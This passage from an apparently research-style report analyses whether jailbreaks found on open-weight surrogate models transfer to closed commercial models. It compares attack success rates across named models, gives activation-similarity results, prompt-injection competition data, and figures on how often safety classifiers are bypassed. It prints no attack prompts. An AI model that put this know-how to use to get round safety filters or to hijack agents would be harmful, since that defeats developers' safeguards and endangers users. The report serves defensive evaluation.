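*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem, which is that the usual way of training the critic can miss the largest discrepancy and make the bound look tighter than it should. The paper's correction found the largest value in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. The flaw only affects tasks with more than two classes, so it wouldn't matter for a yes-or-no label such as jailbreak success.

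Their other experiment is more relevant because they deliberately altered up to half of the target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. The corrected method performed better than the older ones, but Marchant and colleagues still warn that the assumptions behind such bounds may not hold in practice, and cite these experiments as evidence.

Stavropoulos studies more cautious learners that can decline to answer when the target looks too different, but must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. With identical prompts, they would have to accept both the copy and the refuser. Their guarantee would still hold, but only because it includes the unknown λ.

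### Prior knowledge has to come from somewhere

Dismissing the refuser as unrealistic may be reasonable, but it relies on information about the target, and the estimate then comes from that information. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the target is the copy and a 10% chance that it is the refuser, while another thinks the reverse. Their expected values for ASR_T are 90% and 10%. The surrogate data are equally likely under both targets, so by Bayes' rule neither researcher's estimate changes, however much data they collect.

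Prior knowledge about the target therefore needs testing like any other claim about it. A researcher who believes that ASR_T is usually between 20% and 60% can write down that range, then check it against closed models that someone has tested. If only half of all closed models fell inside the range, the chance that five picked at random would all do so would be 1/32, or about 3%, so five out of five would be real evidence for the range. But that evidence would come from testing targets, and it would apply to a sixth closed model only if that model resembled the other five.

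## Does similarity between open-weight models predict transfer between them?

When the target is another open-weight model, researchers can compare its activations with the surrogate's and try every jailbreak on both. They can then check whether models with similar activations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. If a similarity measure doesn't predict transfer between open-weight models, there is little reason to rely on it for a closed model.

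### Twenty models and 380 pairs

Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test. They studied 380 pairs of models, drawn from seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the same 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Each model generated ten responses to each prompt, and the judge scored the resulting two million or so responses.

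The similarity measure used a separate set of 10,000 harmless prompts. For each one, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word), four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. They then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each entry in a list is a link between two prompts, and two models are similar if they have many links in common:

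similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

If the two models' lists for each prompt share 50 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 0.33, because the two lists contain 150 distinct entries between them. Unrelated lists would share about one entry by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to sharing about 67 of the 100 entries.

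The outcome measure was AUROC, or how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate separates prompts that work on the target from those that fail. No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC, but pairs with low similarity varied widely, and some had AUROCs as high as the similar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose much more steadily with similarity.

A bound would produce the same one-sided pattern. In Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, a small divergence and a small λ limit how much worse a classifier can do on the target, while large values allow any outcome. But the nearest-neighbour measure isn't a term in the theorem, and nothing guarantees that similar models will share jailbreaks. The refuser from the previous section, the surrogate behind a filter, would have a similarity of 1 and still block every jailbreak. Safety training could have a similar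 effect if it changed a model's responses to harmful prompts but not its activations on harmless ones. The pattern is therefore an observation about these 20 models.

The 380 pairs give only 190 distinct results, because both the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same in either direction. In 57 of those, both models belong to the same family and probably share much of their training. Whether two models share a family might predict the AUROC nearly as well as the similarity of their activations, but the researchers didn't test this. The steadier trend among large models comes from six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker on new models.

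AUROC measures ranking, so the study doesn't show that similarity predicts a transfer rate. It also includes no closed target model. Randomness in the responses further limits any prediction of a single attempt. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

### Making a surrogate more similar

Models from the same family might share jailbreaks for reasons that have little to do with how similar their activations are. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues trained three surrogates to be more similar to a target from another family, using only the target's answers to harmless questions. Similarity rose by at least 0.10 in each case, with the largest increase from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks from all three surrogates then transferred better.

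This is better evidence than the comparison across pairs, because each surrogate is its own control. It still doesn't show that similarity caused the improvement. Learning from the target's answers may also change a surrogate's style and knowledge, and transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two didn't rise together because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. They tried only three pairs, with one training setup.

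The experiment also makes the regulator's question from the start of this report harder to answer. A forecast of jailbreak transfer based on a newly released model's similarity to closed models may soon become inaccurate, because anyone can train the model further.

### Transfer in each direction

Averaging the two directions of transfer can hide large differences between them. For example, AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.65 have the same average as two AUROCs of 0.80. Studies that report the directions separately often find that jailbreaks transfer better from a model that is hard to jailbreak to one that is easy to jailbreak than the other way around.

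*CCJA* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks from models with stronger safety training lost no more than 5% of their success on models with weaker training. In the other direction, the loss was typically about 20%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reported a strong asymmetry among open-weight models, with the largest much less vulnerable to jailbreaks found on the others.

Model size alone doesn't explain how well jailbreaks transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks transferred better from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a three-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the other direction. The paper describes the Llama model as more aligned, and jailbreaks found on Qwen almost never worked on it.

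As in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, most jailbreaks that work on the harder model probably also work on the easier one, but not the other way round. Knowing which model is harder to jailbreak therefore helps predict this asymmetry, which a symmetric similarity measure can't do. An open-weight surrogate is likely to be easier to jailbreak than a well-defended closed target, so an attacker would be transferring jailbreaks in the less favourable direction.

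Transfer from large models to small ones shows how much the target matters. Cai and colleagues generated jailbreaks on three large open-weight models and tried them on six small ones with 125 million to one billion parameters. The transfer rate was as high as 0.88 with one type of attack, but with another it never exceeded 0.53 and was mostly below 0.2.

The highest rates were on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, neither of which is in the same family as any of the large models. OPT-125M is a 2022 model with no safety training, so an attack had little to overcome. Two models from the newer SmolLM2 series were much less susceptible, although one also has only 135 million parameters.

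### Predicting which attacks succeed

A single number for a pair of models can't explain why one jailbreak transfers between them and another fails. Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attacks themselves. They studied adversarial suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless text found by automated search and added to a harmful request. For each of four small open-weight models, they generated 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

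They tried to explain the outcomes with three features based on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The first is how strongly the request alone activates this direction. The second is how far the suffix shifts the activations away from refusal, and the third is how far it shifts them in unrelated directions.

| Suffixes from | Tried on | Share of variance the three features explain |
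|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | 0.04 |

The shift away from refusal was the most important feature on three of the four models. On Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no feature had a statistically significant effect, probably because too few attacks succeeded to detect one.

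These figures measure how well the features fit results that Ball and colleagues already had, not how well the same formula would predict results on a new model. The range from 0.19 to 0.69 within single models suggests the formula would need refitting for each new one. A researcher would also need a closed model's activations to compute the features for it.

A suffix generated for one request tended to work better on requests with similar meanings, but similarity in meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variance, and almost none on Vicuna. A divergence that compares only the meanings of two sets of requests would therefore probably be little help in predicting which suffixes work on both.

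### Identical behaviour, different activations

Some dissimilar pairs in Angell and colleagues' study had a high AUROC. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a reason with a short proof about two simplified networks. The first network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and multiplies these by a list of weights w to get its output:

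f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input that fools one also fools the other. Likewise, two language models that respond identically to every text share every text jailbreak, however different their activations are.

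An attack that changes the representation directly usually affects the two networks differently. Adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. Suppose Q is a random rotation and the representation has 4,096 numbers. The attack that works best on the first network typically has about 1/64 of its effect on the second, and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The chance that its effect is at least a tenth as large, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

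Rotating the activations doesn't change which prompts are closest together, so Angell and colleagues' measure gives a rotated copy a similarity of 1. But Q could also stretch one number in the activations a thousandfold, with the weights shrinking to match. The nearest neighbours would then depend almost entirely on that number, and the two networks could have a very low similarity even though they behave identically. Similarity alone therefore can neither rule out perfect transfer nor guarantee it.

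Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that researchers optimise and feed directly into a model in place of words. They split eight models into three groups by the length of their activations, which a soft prompt has to match. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on the others in its group, but soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama model that differed only in further training.

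Two similarity measures gave different results for independently developed models. Average cosine similarity, which compares the directions of activations, was above 0.9 for versions of the same model and below 0.05 for independent ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how models arrange a set of inputs, was above 0.99 for versions of the same model but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones, so some unrelated pairs scored almost as high as related ones. Gupta and colleagues note that neither measure has been proven to capture transfer, and that their soft prompts varied a lot in effectiveness from run to run.

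### Why image jailbreaks often failed to transfer

The same distinction may explain a puzzling result about models that accept both images and text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to jailbreak more than 40 open-weight models. The images always worked on the models they were optimised for, but had little or no effect on others. Transfer didn't improve when the models shared a language model or an image-processing component, or when one image was optimised against eight models at once.

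Images transferred only between very closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical components, and three were then trained on extra data. An image optimised on the model without extra data raised the other three models' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image optimised after the model's first pass through its data scored about 40% after the third pass, not far above the 30% without an attack.

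Attacking eight models closely related to a target usually brought the target's score close to its maximum. Even attacking all eight had no effect on the one exception, a model that started from the same components but was trained in two stages instead of one. Starting from the same components was therefore not enough for transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

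Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks transfer poorly between these models because an image acts more like a change to a model's activations than like text. In each model, an adapter converts the image into numbers that the language model can process. The adapters produced very different numbers for the same image, so an attack tuned to one was unlikely to work on another. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the adapter and optimised its output directly, the attacks did transfer. Their explanation applies to models with adapters, and they leave open whether it also applies to models that process images and text together from the start.

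They also tested text jailbreaks on 16 models from a collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Jailbreaks optimised on two of the models transferred to the other 14 with success rates from 0% to 100%, and seemed to transfer better when the models shared a language model. A single similarity score for each pair can't predict both results, because transfer depends on the type of attack.

The choice of attack affects transfer even when every jailbreak is text. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the attack objective but kept the same Llama 3 surrogate and seven targets, and the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Because the models were the same, their similarity can't explain the increase.

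### The baseline a similarity measure has to beat

Much of the variation in transfer might come from how strong each set of jailbreaks is and how easy each target is to jailbreak, rather than from how the two models are related. A sensible baseline would therefore predict transfer from the ASR on the surrogate and the target's general robustness, which researchers can estimate from how often other jailbreaks work on that target.

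Suppose jailbreaks from surrogate A work 60% of the time on target C and 20% of the time on target D. Jailbreaks from surrogate B work 50% of the time on C. The baseline predicts 10% for B on D, because B's jailbreaks are 10 points weaker than A's and D is 40 points harder than C. A measured rate of 10% would leave nothing for a similarity measure to explain, but if the rate is 30%, the extra 20 points might come from a weakness that B and D share.

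Yang and colleagues' new objective raised the ASR on the targets, but it also raised the ASR on the surrogate, from 31.5% to 85.2%. The targets' average ASR was 58% of the surrogate's before the change and 59% after it, so stronger jailbreaks alone could account for the whole improvement on the targets. With a Llama 2 surrogate, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which fits that explanation less well. The surrogates' original ASRs also varied a good deal between runs, so neither ratio is precise.

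With the new objective, the targets' robustness had a much larger effect than the choice of surrogate. These are the ASRs on the four open-weight targets that the researchers attacked from both surrogates:

| Target | Llama 3 surrogate | Llama 2 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Yi-1.5 | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemma | 10.7% | 15.8% |

The targets rank in the same order in both columns. Switching surrogates changed the ASR by 5 to 8 points, while switching targets could change it by more than 75. Using each rate in one column as the prediction for the other gives an average error of about 6 points, without any information about the models' activations. However, both surrogates are Llama models, and results might differ more between less closely related surrogates.

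The two Llama models didn't share many jailbreaks, despite having the same developer. Only 5.2% of attempts with Llama 2's jailbreaks worked on Llama 3, compared with 81.8% on Qwen2, which comes from a different company. Llama 3's jailbreaks worked on Llama 2 in 21.0% of attempts.

Model family made little difference in *JailBound* either. Its jailbreaks came from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They succeeded at rates of 35.5%, 37.7% and 49.8% on three smaller Qwen2.5 models, an average of 41%. On four Llama models, the rates ranged from 24.0% to 50.2% and averaged 35%. The six-point difference between the averages is small compared with the differences within each family.

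*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer to isolating the relationship between two models, because its researchers trained 150 models under controlled conditions. For each pair, they took the tenth of prompts to which one model was most vulnerable and calculated a transfer ratio. The average ratio was 0.994 for the most closely matched pairs ("MZ twins"), 0.931 for other pairs with the same training recipe, and 0.918 for pairs with different recipes. Excluding the twins, sharing a recipe made a difference of only 0.013 for these prompts.

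Individual prompts were less predictable. Vulnerability to each prompt correlated at 0.811 between models with the same recipe, which leaves about a third of the variance unshared. Measurement noise probably accounts for only a small part of that, since the vulnerability scores had a reliability of about 0.95 in the models tested. If even models with the same recipe differ this much, a similarity measure is unlikely to predict every prompt's result on an unrelated target.

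Angell and colleagues' use of AUROC partly controls for the baseline, because a target doesn't get a high AUROC just by being easy to jailbreak. But a pair with no special relationship can still have a high AUROC if some prompts are strong on almost every model and others are weak everywhere, which is quite likely with 33 different strategies in the collection. A fairer comparison would rank the prompts by their average strength on the other 18 models, then check how much the surrogate's scores improve the ranking, and whether they improve it more when the surrogate resembles the target.

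One could also use their data to predict each pair's transfer rate from the surrogate's ASR and the target's robustness, then test whether adding similarity reduces the error on a held-out model family. Estimating robustness only requires running more prompts if the target is open-weight, but for a closed target the estimate has to come from published results or from querying the model.

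## How often do jailbreaks transfer to closed models, and what else stands in the way?

Published rates of transfer from open-weight surrogates to closed models range from about 2% to 98%. The rate depends partly on the target model, but also heavily on the type of attack, the harmful requests and the number of tries.

### Recent measurements

The newest figures are in *JailBound*, from November 2026, which used the same prompts and judge for every target. Two versions of a search on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct each produced 169 prompts, and a judge model called Octopus-SEval-14B scored the targets' responses. These are the averages for the two sets:

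| Closed target | ASR_T |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% |

OpenChat-3.6-8B, one of the most susceptible open-weight targets, had a rate of 67.7%. But one open-weight Llama model had a rate of 24.0%, about the same as the closed Claude Haiku 4.5, so closed models did not always resist better than open ones. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because with 169 prompts, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

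The prompts worked about 60% of the time on Qwen, the surrogate. Two models' ASRs can't differ by more than their disagreement rate, so Qwen and Claude Opus 4.5 must have disagreed on at least 42% of the prompts. That makes λ at least 0.42 for this pair. With the same surrogate and prompts, the minimum λ for Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.12.

Of two sets of prompts, the one that worked more often on the surrogate, Qwen, worked less often on every target. It succeeded 71.6% of the time on Qwen, compared with 48.4% for the other set, but on Claude Opus 4.5 it succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 21.3%. *JailBound* suggests that this set may have fitted the surrogate too closely.

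In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer targets in September and October 2026, using images instead of text. They optimised the images on Qwen3-VL-8B, used GPT-6 as the judge and averaged five runs. The ASR was 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results may not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' failure to transfer images between open-weight models, because the newer method may depend on access to the target. It uses small classifiers that learn from a target's observed responses which images are likely to work. The rates also cover 13 kinds of request, some much less dangerous than others. On GPT-5.6, requests for financial advice (60%) and legal opinions (56%) succeeded more often than average.

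Attacks can also unfold over several turns of conversation. *CoFiBreak* (2026) developed such attacks using only Llama 3.1 8B, then replayed them unchanged on closed models. These are the results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Closed target | ASR_T with one try | ASR_T with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% |

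If every request had the same 13.2% chance of success per try on Opus 4.6 and the tries were independent, at least one of ten tries would succeed on 76% of requests. The measured rate was 52.8%, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The single-try rate on Opus 4.6 was about twice as high, 27.9%, on AdvBench, another standard set of requests.

Some studies of smaller closed models report higher rates. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports 70% to 77% for a group of targets that includes GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 52.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku rate is more than double *JailBound*'s for the same model, though the attacks and requests were different. *MJ* (2026) reports an average of 98.45% on GPT-4.1-mini, across three sets of requests and three judges. The researchers trained a language model to attack the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B,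 then used it against GPT-4.1-mini without further training. Because they transferred the attacker rather than a fixed list of prompts, the version of the theorem with identical prompts doesn't apply.

Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known early method of finding transferable jailbreaks in 2023. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, retested it on 100 harmful requests, with 15 tries for each and HarmBench's own judge. They also sent the same requests without any jailbreak:

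| Closed target | 2023 method | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 5% |

More than half of the requests succeeded on GPT-3.5 without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks added less than 50 percentage points to its 99% success rate. They added nothing on Claude Sonnet 4. Few transfer studies report how often requests succeed without a jailbreak on their closed targets, which makes their transfer rates harder to interpret.

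### What the public competitions found

The most complete record of transfer between current commercial models is for a related attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's interests. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

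The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on the open-weight Qwen3 VL. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had already succeeded on. Of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked much more often on weaker models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

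Researchers found the same asymmetry between open-weight models. The competition may have overstated transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally jailbroken. The rerun success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or a little more. If an attack works half the time on its source model, it would transfer to a perfect copy of that model at a rate of about 50%. The success lost in transfer is therefore better measured against the rerun rate than against 100%.

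*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which most attacks were specific to one task and model, but a substantial minority worked widely. Models' average susceptibility to transferred attacks did not correlate strongly with their scores on a difficult science test, so general capability is a poor proxy for robustness.

### The same prompts on different closed models

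An average jailbreak success rate across closed models can hide large differences between them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 fixed jailbreaks on closed models from four companies in June and July 2026. The jailbreaks did not come from a surrogate, so the results are not transfer rates. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains.

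An experienced tester built 500 of the jailbreaks by hand. Of those, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. By this measure, the results for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 differed on 77% of the tester's jailbreaks.

No universal jailbreaks were found, but some attempts could still have worked on individual requests. A jailbreak had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain to pass the first round. A human check of a sample of the results also found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of real successes.

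The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' 42% for GPT-5.6. Timm and colleagues used text prompts in the areas that developers defend most heavily, and a model can be very robust there while still giving legal advice it should have declined to give.

### A model and a deployed service

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to several layers of defence around the model. These layers are a basic problem for predicting transfer, because the surrogate is usually a bare model while the target is a model inside a service. The service may include classifiers that check the user's prompt, the model's response or both. It may also give the model developer instructions that users never see, which can change its response to the same prompt.

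The developer can also monitor accounts. Luo and Han warn that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules. If a researcher sends 1,000 jailbreaks from one account, the later ones might therefore face stricter filters than the earlier ones, and the measured ASR_T would depend on the order of the prompts.

A model's settings also affect how hard it is to jailbreak, so its name alone is not enough to identify the target. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more before answering. They mostly used high reasoning settings, while Luo and Han turned reasoning off.

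The effect of a filter is easy to calculate:

ASR_T = ASR on the bare model × (1 − share of those successes that the filter stops)

Suppose 80% of prompts succeed on the bare model and filters stop 95% of those successful prompts. Then ASR_T is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, however similar the surrogate is to the bare model. If the surrogate is an exact copy, ASR_S is 80% and the disagreement rate is 76%.

When a filter is strong, knowing how much it stops helps predict ASR_T far more than knowing the success rate on the bare model. If the filter stops 95% of successes, ASR_T is between 3% and 5% for any bare-model success rate from 60% to 100%. But if the bare-model rate is 80%, ASR_T is 8% with a filter that stops 90% of successes, 4% with one that stops 95%, and 0.8% with one that stops 99%. A similarity measure could at best help estimate the bare-model rate.

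A 4% success rate doesn't make a service safe from a persistent attacker. If someone tries ten different jailbreaks for the same request, and each has an independent 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 34%. It is lower if the filter detects something all ten have in common.

### How much do filters stop?

The 95% in this example is close to a measured figure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter to check the prompt and another to check the response as the model produces it. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 86% succeeded without the filters. Anthropic's *Next Generation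 Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% succeeded with them, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

That figure comes from a test of filters for chemical weapons, and a filter for one subject does little to stop requests on another. The high transfer rates in studies with broad sets of requests are therefore compatible with very strong protection in a few areas. Anthropic also generated the test prompts itself. They included attacks designed to get around the filters, but a determined outsider might think of others.

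Human attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking a later version, someone found a universal jailbreak. The later version increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified two classes of attack that could get past the original design, and replaced it with one that judges each response together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the researchers' implementation of the old design, and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old, but two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison.

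The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the rewards programme broke an intermediate version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Part of the final system uses the model's activations, so a block rate measured with one model may not hold when the developer replaces the model.

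Luo and Han tested combinations of publicly available defences. On GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Vicuna, two filters that check responses reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when used alone. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would stop about 90% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. They stopped 83.7%, which suggests that they tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplying the failure rates of several filters will therefore usually overestimate how well they work together.

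The three combinations that Luo and Han recommend reduced attack success by 90% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 85% to 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but also refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts from a test of excessive caution. Luo and Han chose these smaller models partly because their attacks almost never succeeded on the most advanced closed models in trial runs, which left too few successes to measure how much the extra filters helped.

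### When the target responds to attacks

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem assumes that both domains stay fixed. The source and target can be very different, but the target's labelling rule must not change between calculating λ and using the bound. The developer of a closed service can change it at any time, and has reason to do so as soon as a jailbreak becomes known.

The triangle inequality shows what this does to the bound. For a fixed set of prompts, call the share whose outcome on the target has changed since the measurement the drift. Then

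later target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + earlier λ + drift

Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks all work on the surrogate and 300 also work on the target. For the classifier "every prompt works", the target error is 0.7, and so is λ. The developer then blocks 270 of the 300. The drift is 0.27, ASR_T falls from 30% to 3%, and the bound becomes

0.97 ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.70 + 0.27

The theorem holds before and after the change, but the old λ is no longer the right one.

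The drift also depends on which prompts people use and publish. Developers block jailbreaks because someone has shown that they work, so evidence that a published jailbreak transfers is also a reason to expect it to stop working soon. The spam example is different because measuring the filter's errors doesn't change what a new user counts as spam.

Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before testing them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. Luo and Han's results support that expectation. With five tries per request, three well-known jailbreaks succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests on Vicuna, but on none on GPT-4o and at most 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Requests without a jailbreak succeeded more often on the two closed models, at 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think newer models have probably had safety training against these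 jailbreaks.

Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the tester's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did the same or worse in the other four domains.

Two studies found opposite changes in attack success rates from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The rate rose from 36.2% to 47.5% for *JailBound*'s jailbreaks, but fell from 45% to 16% for Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injections. The prompt injection comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, since up to 369 of the attacks were collected because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 369 worked again, leaving them out would only lower the older model's rate to about 36%.

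Attackers adapt too, dropping jailbreaks that no longer work and looking for new ones, so the distribution of prompts shifts along with the target. A guarantee that covered any response from either side would again range from 0% to 100%.

A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on how fast outcomes can change. Suppose the outcomes of at most 10% of a fixed set of prompts change each month. If the measured ASR_T is 30%, it will be between 20% and 40% a month later, but after three months it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The developer could estimate such a limit from its update records, but outsiders would have to keep testing the service.

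## What can public facts or a few queries to the target tell?

With no information about the target, a researcher can't distinguish a copy of the surrogate from a model that refuses everything. But outsiders usually know something about a closed model, and many can send it prompts. These are the main levels of access, from least to most:

| Access to the target | What an outsider can see | What that can help estimate |
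|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Benchmark scores, developer, sometimes the base model | Roughly how easy the target is to jailbreak |
| Harmless queries | Ordinary replies | Whether the target has a known relative, or has changed |
| A few test attacks | Which of those jailbreaks work | The ASR on similar prompts, within sampling error |
| Token probabilities | How likely each next word was | The same quantities, with fewer repeated samples |
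| Weights | Activations and all the model's calculations | Everything about the bare model, but nothing about filters around it |

Token probabilities save queries because one query can show that a reply had a 1% chance of starting with a particular word, which would take hundreds of samples to estimate. They don't directly give the chance of a harmful answer, which depends on the whole reply. Anyone with the target's weights can compare activations as Angell and colleagues did, but can also run the jailbreaks and count the successes.

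### Public benchmark scores

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict attack success from general capability. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 target models, including closed models from Google and OpenAI, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using several attack methods, and the researchers kept the highest ASR for each pairing.

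Their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

For each target, they fitted a straight line to the results of all the attackers:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k describes how quickly the ASR falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. The constant b determines the ASR when the two are equally capable.

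More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. A curve based only on the target's test score explained 83% of the variance in the highest ASR against each target. That figure excludes four early Llama models, which were far more robust than expected from their scores.

The lines fitted to individual targets explained about 80% of the variance in ASR for most of the Qwen2.5 models, but 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for OpenAI's o3. According to the fitted lines, an attacker exactly as capable as its target would succeed 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B and 14% of the time against Llama 3 8B. Panfilov and colleagues attribute such differences in success rate to safety training, which a general capability test doesn't measure and developers rarely describe in enough detail to compare.

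The average curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for the closed reasoning models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. That is encouraging, but they had curves for several families and learned which one worked best by attacking the closed models. Someone who picked the Llama 3 curve would have predicted lower attack success rates.

The range of the data is another limitation. The strongest attacker scored 62% on the test, and every closed reasoning model scored higher than every attacker. Small differences in score also matter more near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% changes the gap by 0.20, and going from 90% to 95% changes it by 0.75. With a slope of 2, the second change would cut a predicted ASR from 50% to 18%.

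These attackers also revised their prompts after seeing the target's replies, so the results are not transfer rates. The method might still provide a rough estimate of a target's general robustness, which the baseline for predicting transfer requires, but even that estimate would depend on the requests. When the researchers repeated one of the attacks with different requests, the ASRs were much higher, although the new requests concerned catastrophic risks.

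### Shared ancestry

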